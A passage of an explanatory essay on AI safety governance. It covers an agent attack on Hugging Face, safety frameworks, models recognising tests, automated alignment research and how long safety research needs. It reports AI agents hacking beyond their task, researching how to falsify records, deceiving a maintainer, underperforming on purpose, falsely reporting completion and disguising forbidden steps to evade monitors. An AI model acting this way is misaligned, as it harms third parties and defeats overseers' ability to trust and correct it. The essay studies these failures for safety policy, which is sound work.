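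The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* adds that most of the roughly 17,600 actions recovered from the attack were part of failed attempts, and that the only customer content reached was five datasets, apparently related to hacking tests. But Recorded Future's analysts reject the idea that the incident was a harmless laboratory accident.

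Woodward and Buckley both spoke before Wijk and colleagues published their findings, which make the dog comparison less apt. The agents divided up work, pressed one another to make sacrifices and researched ways to falsify their records, and many noted that what they were doing was wrong. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, had already objected that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task. The agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters and did little damage largely because they were looking for information about a test, so the limited damage doesn't show that they were incapable of more.

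Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, warned against exaggerating in the other direction. In July he suspected that some of the models had received no alignment training. If so, the attack would not be evidence that such training fails. He added that the training might not have prevented the attack.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was more alarmed than she had expected to be. Six months earlier, a typical known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test or opening a forbidden file. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that her impression, compared with those cases, is that the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought that within about six months agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, which could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to find it. The July agents made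 little effort to hide from people, but later agents might try to, so she is not sure there will be another warning as clear.

The attack is good evidence for Barak's view that misaligned behaviour can appear while people can still stop it. It is much less informative about Yudkowsky and Soares's third step, because these agents had no chance of taking over and so no reason to wait for one.

People could learn so much from the attack partly because the agents' reasoning was readable. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, gave OpenAI credit for not training its models to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning. Such training would have made the models look better and taught them to conceal more, but a company under pressure to show quick improvement might use it.

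Outside investigators' access also matters. METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to the training that caused it and check whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to do either. OpenAI agreed the questions with them in advance, set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important removals. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* said AI companies should give investigators the access and independence that the NTSB has after a plane crash, and that the law should require it if the companies refuse.

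## Whether developers can tell how dangerous a system is

Investigators read the records after the attack to work out what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. To prevent such an attack, a developer has to judge how dangerous a model is before it does any harm. The leading AI companies have each published a safety framework, a set of rules for making that judgement and acting on it.

### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

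The frameworks mostly work the same way. A company chooses the abilities that worry it most, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and defines a threshold for each. It then tests new models, trying to bring out everything they can do. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies typically run these tests during training, before release and afterwards. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards, and if those are inadequate, the company is supposed to halt.

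OpenAI went through these steps with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. On 7 August, after preliminary tests, the company announced that it could not rule out this level. It slowed work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After further automated tests and trials by experts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

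In the meantime OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests that tried to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through, so OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking functions to selected testers and added software that can stop the model if its reasoning or actions look unauthorised. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra computing for this kind of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of that used by the work it monitors.

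Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches the threshold for AI research if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one. It extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

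### Promises that changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, led many readers to think the company would stop on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, in February 2026, moved away from that. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite explained that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments, but that people could easily think it was "binding ourselves to the mast". The employee also felt some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

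The new policy commits Anthropic to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and risk reports that estimate the danger from all the models it has in use. An April update allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research institute, considers it better for the company to be honest about its limits than to make promises it would not keep. But the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

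In April 2025, Fortune reported, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Since the July attack, OpenAI has mostly tightened its rules. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) reports that a new model must now pass an alignment test before OpenAI's staff can use it widely, and that the company is rewriting its safety framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

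The companies made all these changes themselves and could reverse them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, promised that the company would slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. But he acknowledged in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that frontier developers largely set their own rules, and he asked for mandatory ones.

### The model OpenAI shelved

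OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. According to Jackson (2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*), it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. OpenAI gave up a valuable product, since people expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

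This is good evidence that the practice can work, because the tests found a fault before customers did and the company accepted a delay. That November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

The episode also shows that alignment can get worse from one model to the next. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, but the model's successor behaved worse. This suggests that developers cannot always generalise from one generation to the next.

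Outsiders can't tell how dangerous OpenAI's shelved model was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place. If OpenAI fixed the later model that way, its better scores would be weaker evidence than the earlier model's bad scores. Jackson praised the decision to halt the rollout but thought a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI might decide differently if a rival were about to overtake it.

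### Why danger is easier to show than safety

Developers know a model can do something dangerous if it does so in a test. If it doesn't, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have known how to bring it out. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

Rare faults are also easy to miss. By the rule of three, a model that behaves well in 300 tests could still misbehave in up to 1 percent of similar tasks. If customers gave it a million such tasks a day, it could misbehave 10,000 times a day.

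Ruling out a dangerous ability gets harder as models get closer to having it. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of the company's thresholds for automating AI research. But it said that being confident of this was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

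The company's first policy called for tests that would give warning well before a threshold, with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, it acknowledged that it could not confidently predict abilities that far ahead with its techniques. The physicists who asked whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere could calculate their margin of safety, but AI developers mostly find out what a larger model can do by training it.

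### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural tests are less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. As an invented example, suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a safe model fails a certain test 1 percent of the time by accident. A dangerous model fails 90 percent of the time if it doesn't detect the test, but always passes if it does.

| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | Chance the model is dangerous after a pass | Chance the model is dangerous after a failure |
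|---|---|---|
| Never | 1% | 91% |
| Half the time | 6% | 83% |
| Nine times in ten | 9% | 50% |

In the last row, a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10 percent to 9 percent, so the developer learns almost nothing from it. A failure still raises the chance to 50 percent. Recognition therefore weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran into this problem while investigating one of its own tests. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive the person who maintained it, though the institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" in its assessment.

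The institute replayed the scenario and published the results that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. A developer who relied on those answers would have expected the model to behave much better than it did.

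Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often identified the situation as a test. The newer models may be better behaved, better at detecting tests, or both. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra are similarly ambiguous. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement if Astra did not detect that it was being tested.

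Developers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises it is being tested, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning reveals, and less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI has not reported that it does this unprompted. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Some of that drop could come from Astra revealing less, if the warnings depend partly on written reasoning.

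### Problems that came to light late

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the incidents that Anthropic and the UK institute reported as similar to the attack on Hugging Face but less complex.

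Anthropic called the effects minimal, but it was slow to find at least one of the incidents. In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but it may make the tests less realistic and so easier for a model to recognise. Developers have to accept either some risk to other people or some doubt about how a model behaves in the real world.

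### Less time for each model

Good tests take time. Under its first policy, Anthropic tested its models every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because its staff wanted to improve the tests, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushing. Companies have since begun releasing models much faster.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From OpenAI's first public warning about GPT-6 Astra to its release | 27 days |
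| From GPT-6 Astra's release to the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 4 to 8 weeks |
| Delay in detecting and reporting the false police tip | 2 months |
| Anthropic's testing interval before October 2024 | 3 months |
| Anthropic's testing interval from October 2024 | 6 months |

When a company releases a new model every month or two, it may not discover a fault that takes two months to detect until it has replaced the model. By then the successor may have the same fault and may have helped build the one after it.

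Models' abilities also change more between tests. IFP says the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, the best models at the end of a six-month interval can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as those at the beginning. IFP adds that, in the most worrying scenarios where AI takes over AI research, jumps as large as the one Anthropic's Mythos models made in hacking could come every week or even every day. By the time a four-week test finished, the tested model would then be several generations behind the newest one.

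Developers can automate many tests, and faster AI will help with those. Watching how a model behaves over a week of independent work still takes about a week, unless the model runs faster. Researchers also need time to work out why a test failed.

To protect some of this time, Amodei has proposed that companies be required to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, between developing a significantly more capable model and using it to improve future models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, notes that Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait. Even 90 days is half the interval Anthropic chose in 2024 to avoid rushed testing.

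### Safety cases and outside evaluators

Thresholds rely on testers to find a danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue that the system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the debate about how to do this for frontier AI is still young. In a safety case for using a new model internally, a company might claim that the model can't cause a catastrophe. If it can, the company could argue that its monitors would stop any attempt, or that the model would not try. A reviewer would then look for gaps in the evidence for each claim.

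The first argument is the easiest to support, but companies are becoming unable to use it. OpenAI could not use it for Astra's hacking ability, so it had to rely on monitoring and the model's good behaviour. The evidence for both is weaker when models can recognise tests and sometimes evade monitors if told to.

OpenAI wants developers to prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI ability brings unplanned complications.

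Outside evaluators could check a company's case. Amodei wants the law to require frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee. They would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate and work as described. They could also see failed tests and unreleased models that the company might leave out of a public report.

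The AI Futures Project supports embedded evaluators but argues against using safety cases, for now, to set the pace of AI development. Lifland, one of its members, thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment. He would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which inspectors can measure.

The AI Futures Project had described many of these difficulties in its earlier proposals for regulation. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Assessments of near-term risk would also give companies little reason to fund safety research that pays off only years later. If officials came to rely on a badly run assessment system, it could displace rules that are harder to manipulate.

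Choosing the assessors would be a problem even if they were all honest. The group suggests taking a weighted average of their estimates. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's risk at 0.2, 1 and 5 percent a month. The average is about 2.1 percent, above the group's example limit of 1 percent, so the company would have to slow down. If the government replaced the most worried assessor with someone who also said 0.2 percent, the average would fall to about 0.5 percent and the company could carry on. Forecasters' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than this, so the choice of assessors could easily determine whether a company has to slow down.

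The group's own proposals also contain much of the case for the other side. A fixed limit on research computing provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is more valuable later, when AI is more dangerous and can help more with safety research. A limit also does little about a particular bad model, because the company can keep using it. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to it, the most useful response is to withdraw that model, and having to defend a safety case gives the company a strong reason to do so.

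For now, assessments are more useful for stopping a model than for approving one. A regulator doesn't need an exact estimate of risk to act on a clear failure, and OpenAI apparently didn't need one to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Letting a developer go faster because its model passed would require much more confidence in the tests than anyone has reason to feel today. Consistent with this, Lifland wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, despite "many huge problems" with how they would decide, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks in the public interest.

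## Whether safety research can finish in time

A developer that finds a model too dangerous can hold it back only for as long as its rivals allow. In that time, researchers have to find a way to make the model safe. Gan has calculated how productive they would have to be for a government to keep two promises: that the monthly risk of catastrophe never exceeds a set ceiling, and that no level of AI capability arrives more than a year later than it would have without regulation.

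### Gan's model

The model covers the takeoff, during which capability, F, rises from 0 to 1. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the state hazard of running a model of capability F, k(F) is the step hazard of each unit of capability gained, and the pace is the capability gained per month. The last factor shows how much safety knowledge reduces the hazard. If S is zero, the factor is 1 and there is no protection. Adding ln 2 to S halves the hazard. Knowledge gained early protects every later model.

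With no safety knowledge at all, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month. A hazard rate can be higher than 1, and this one would mean a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Safety research therefore has to cut the final hazard by a factor of 57, which is nearly six halvings:

S ≥ ln(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 4.05

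At full speed, a company in Gan's scenario spends 5 percent of its compute on safety, and each month of that research adds about 0.086 to S. This removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the company moved all its compute into safety research, it would have twenty times as much for the purpose, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so it would learn only 2.74 times as fast. That is 0.236 a month, the fastest learning possible in the model. Reaching 4.05 then takes at least

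4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

The government allows 30 months, which is the 18 months the takeoff lasts at full speed plus a permitted delay of 12 months, representing the time a rival would need to catch up. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 17.2 months of nothing but safety research would produce enough knowledge, so the two promises look compatible. If it is less than 0.57 times as productive (17.2/30), even 30 months of nothing but safety research would not be enough, and no rule could keep both promises.

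### Learn, then replay

A company can't really spend thirty months only on safety research, because it also has to develop the AI. Gan proposes a policy he calls "learn-then-replay". For the first twelve months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and its models get no more capable. It then follows its original development schedule, a year late.

The policy works because the supply of compute quadruples during the learning year. At full speed, the company would have used half its compute for capability research. A year later, the same research takes only an eighth of the larger supply, leaving seven eighths available for safety research.

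The replay requires safety knowledge S of 4.74, slightly above the minimum of 4.05, because moving forward at full pace adds step hazard. In Gan's scenario the step hazard equals the state hazard, so the total hazard doubles and the company must halve it once more. If safety research is 0.69 times as productive as assumed, S grows by 1.96 in the learning year and 2.78 during the replay, just reaching 4.74. Above 0.69, the company can keep both promises with learn-then-replay. Gan has neither found a policy that works between 0.57 and 0.69 nor shown that none exists.

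At the productivity Gan originally assumed, learn-then-replay leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe during the takeoff, against 75 percent at full speed. At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance.

Under this plan, customers would get no service for thirty months, a loss Gan values at 13 percent of what they would otherwise receive over five years. A company with investors seems unlikely to survive that. If the government could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, a less disruptive version would be enough. The company would learn for seven and a half months and keep serving customers during the replay. This would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 percent, but the remaining risk would be about 8 percent.

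Like the AI Futures Project's monthly cap, the ceiling alone guarantees little, because thirty months at the ceiling of 0.0492 would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay is much safer because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period and reaches it only at the end.

A government could also keep the ceiling and drop the deadline. Gan simulates a simple rule under which the company delays development only as much as the ceiling requires and spends the saved compute on safety research. At half the assumed productivity, this delays development by about 33 months. At a quarter, it takes more than six years.

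### Where the numbers come from

Gan takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project's worked example, along with the group's guess that requiring safety cases would cut the risk to about 40 percent. None of these inputs is a measurement. He treats the safety-case requirement as a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff and asks how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. Cutting the risk from 75 to 40 percent means reducing the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.51, and a gain of 0.086 a month is enough to do that.

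The productivity that Gan calls 1 is the value that makes one guess consistent with another. It may well be too high, because the AI Futures Project expected part of the improvement to come from safer designs and closer monitoring, not from a year of research. The bounds of 0.57 and 0.69 are fractions of this number. They help show how the parts of the problem are related, but a government can't use them to determine whether it has enough time.

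Gan reran the scenario with guesses of 25, 10 and 5 percent for the full-speed risk, and both bounds stayed the same because he sets the ceiling so that a company obeying it uses up exactly one year of delay. A lower risk therefore comes with a stricter ceiling. At 5 percent, the ceiling is 0.0018 a month. If the government kept the original ceiling of 0.0492 instead, a company with a full-speed risk of 5 percent would need only about one halving, or three months of concentrated work. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe can therefore accept Gan's model and still conclude that there is plenty of time.

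The length of the takeoff matters moderately. When Gan doubles it to 36 months and recalibrates, the bounds fall to 0.50 and 0.59. A shorter takeoff is more worrying. METR has investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets its report as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold for AI research in its own policy, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. If the takeoff lasted nine months and the knowledge required stayed the same, only 21 months would be available, and safety research would have to be at least 0.82 times as productive as assumed.

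The most important assumption is that lessons from weaker models protect stronger ones. If half of the safety knowledge becomes useless during the takeoff, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07, which is more than Gan assumes. Whether the lessons carry over is a version of the old argument between Barak and Yudkowsky, and the model can't settle it.

The best time to pause for safety research depends on how much more productive that research becomes as models improve, and on how much of the early work stays useful. In the basic scenario, a one-year pause that moves research compute into safety does the most good right at the start, where it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of the takeoff, so nearly all of it is still ahead when the research is done early. If safety research becomes three times as productive as models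 improve, and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful, the best time to pause is after about nine months. The gain is small, with the risk falling to 27 percent instead of 30. Waiting much longer is a mistake in any version of the basic scenario, because after about sixteen months the existing model is so dangerous that a pause adds more risk than it removes.

### AI systems as safety researchers

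AI companies hope to make safety research more productive by having AI do it. Researchers tried this twice in 2026 on problems where a computer could score the answer.

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). This stands in for the problem people will face when they supervise AI more capable than themselves. Both models were small, and the strong model was trained to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

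The score measures how much of the gap between teacher and student a training method recovers:

(result − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80 percent of the time. A method that gets the student to 75 percent without those answers scores 0.75.

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They shared their findings on a forum, and they did better when each started from a different idea, because otherwise they soon converged on a few approaches.

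The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another successful method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they adapted the method badly. The agents also sometimes succeeded in ways that nobody wanted. On the mathematics problems, agents noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which let them ignore the teacher.

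The second experiment is closer to everyday safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten known faults, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (abandoning the truth to agree with a user). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small model. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

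Every fault had three to five tests. A method's score was the geometric mean, across those tests, of the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on another would score 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for a method that closed half the gap on both. The agents therefore had little to gain from concentrating on an easy test.

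For all ten faults, the top method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven, after a little over six hours of work on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. But the people had one try each and could not see how their ideas performed, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. The result shows that AI can search through ideas quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't show that AI has better ideas.

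Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to what companies will need. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than fifty sets of training data. The best set had around 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 percent on an automated alignment audit. The version Anthropic released, after all its usual training, scored 72 percent. The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, which probably inflated it.

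On sycophancy, the agents closed between 23 and 29 percent of the gap in two runs of the full system. Nobody has shown that the hazard would fall in the same proportion. If it did, the reduction would be at most half a halving, and Gan's scenario needs nearly six halvings. But the agents took two days or less, and a company could run thousands of them.

A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others wrote training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. But the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

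### Research that nobody can easily score

Both experiments used tasks whose results anyone can check by looking at a number. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls these "number-go-up tasks". People can safely give them even to an AI they don't trust, but they still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and some questions are hard to turn into a number. One such question, and the one Gan's results depend on most, is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

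Capability research has fewer problems of this kind. A company can test a model's coding ability by running the code it writes, but it can't test whether a model would seize power by giving it the chance. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then judge how well the results predict whether a model would seize power. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

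Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could defeat automated safety research even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden goals. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next one is safe. Mistakenly approving a misaligned model at any stage puts that model in charge of the next assessment.

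They expect such mistakes to be hard to catch. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that human reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers will be tempted to skim it.

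Even correct research can mislead if people combine it badly. Suppose the odds that a new model has hidden goals start at even, and ten papers each halve them. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to about 1 in 1,000. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how AI models work, and the theory is wrong, together they may provide little more evidence than a single paper, which would leave the chance at about one in three. Ten papers written by copies of the same model are likely to share assumptions, including some that nobody has noticed.

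Most sciences recover from false beliefs. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They eventually corrected the mistake through experiments, and it did no serious harm in the meantime. But if safety researchers wrongly believe that a dangerous model is safe, the model may cause a catastrophe before they can correct the mistake.

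Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train AI on research tasks that people can grade, and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Or they could break a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can check. Neither remedy is ready, because nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over to a task they can't grade, and existing methods for breaking up judgements don't work well when pieces of evidence share hidden assumptions.

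Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, and they don't estimate how often such errors would occur. Human researchers also make shared mistakes, and they work much more slowly. But the argument does show a weakness in Gan's treatment of safety knowledge as a single stock. If, for illustration, nine tenths of the danger came from faults that researchers can measure and one tenth from faults they can't, agents that eliminated every measurable fault would reduce the hazard by a factor of ten. Gan's scenario requires a factor of 57, so the rest of the reduction would have to come from the faults researchers can't measure.

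### Misbehaviour from one model to the next

Tests of new models give mixed evidence on whether alignment is becoming easier. GPT-6 Astra and the newer Claude models behaved better than their predecessors in some tests, but GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse, and the Claude models may have partly recognised the tests.

Figures for single models don't show a trend. Bowkis and colleagues cite two from the companies' own reports. When given coding tasks that can't be done, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29 percent of samples. The figures come from different companies and different tests, so they don't show which model is more honest either. Comparisons over long periods are difficult in any case, because models become too capable for old tests and researchers have to replace them.

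Total misbehaviour can also rise while the rate of misbehaviour falls. If each new generation of models misbehaves half as often per task as the last, but people give it three times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises by 50 percent. Each incident may be more serious too, since a more capable model can do more damage before anyone stops it.

The record is evidence that developers can reduce a particular fault fairly quickly once they know about it. OpenAI did so after the attack on Hugging Face, and Chen and colleagues' agents did it ten times. The record is much weaker evidence about faults that no one has found yet.

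### A year or two, or many years

This evidence gives reasonable grounds for optimism. Training can reduce known faults within days. A weaker model came close to matching a company's full alignment training with a few thousand examples, and AI systems that do research cost a few dollars an hour. If safety work speeds up along with the rest of AI, it may need little extra time.

Amodei is more cautious than that, but he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability "could greatly reduce the risk". He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can cheat and deceive, so he thinks studying them can provide almost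 endless insight into what goes wrong and how to prevent it.

In his second essay, Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from building AI is not fixed. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-aligned AI to be among the best defences against AI that someone else has built carelessly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that things will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. That is a little harsh, because Amodei does explain what the job involves. But he gives no reason to think a year or two is the right amount of time rather than five or ten.

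The AI Futures Project thinks safety research needs far more time. Lifland writes that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even after accounting for the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI.

Amodei and Lifland are partly answering different questions. Amodei says that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland asks what would make it very small and make people confident that it was. Gan's formulas show how much the length of the pause depends on the target risk. The table assumes a full-speed risk of 75 percent and shows how long a pause at the start of the takeoff, with all compute going to safety research, would have to last to bring the risk down to various levels.

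| Productivity of safety research | Risk falls to 40% | Risk falls to 10% | Risk falls to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 4 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| Half as high | 9 months | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| A quarter as high | 18 months | 4.3 years | 6.8 years |
| A tenth as high | 4 years | 19 years | Never |

The bottom right entry is "never" because the models that already exist carry some risk, and at that productivity the wait alone would add more than 5 percent to the total risk. In the top row, Amodei's year or two is more than enough. Towards the bottom, Lifland's many years look about right, even for a goal as loose as 10 percent. Both men could be reasoning correctly from different beliefs about the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

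The real delays would probably be longer than those in the table. Companies are unlikely to give all their compute to safety research, and the table's estimates also assume that people know how much safety knowledge they have. Checking this takes additional time, and it is the part of the work that AI can least be trusted to do at present. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which would be a serious problem for any plan that relies on such models.

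Chen and colleagues suggest research that might bring the two sides closer together. Researchers would train a model to predict which new faults will appear in the next generation of AI from only what is known about the current one. They would check its predictions against the faults that appeared in earlier generations. If the predictions were accurate, there would be some reason to think that current safety knowledge will protect future models. If they were poor, it would be hard to defend a plan that allows only a year or two for safety research, because researchers can't spend that time preparing for faults they don't expect.

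## How competition sets the pace

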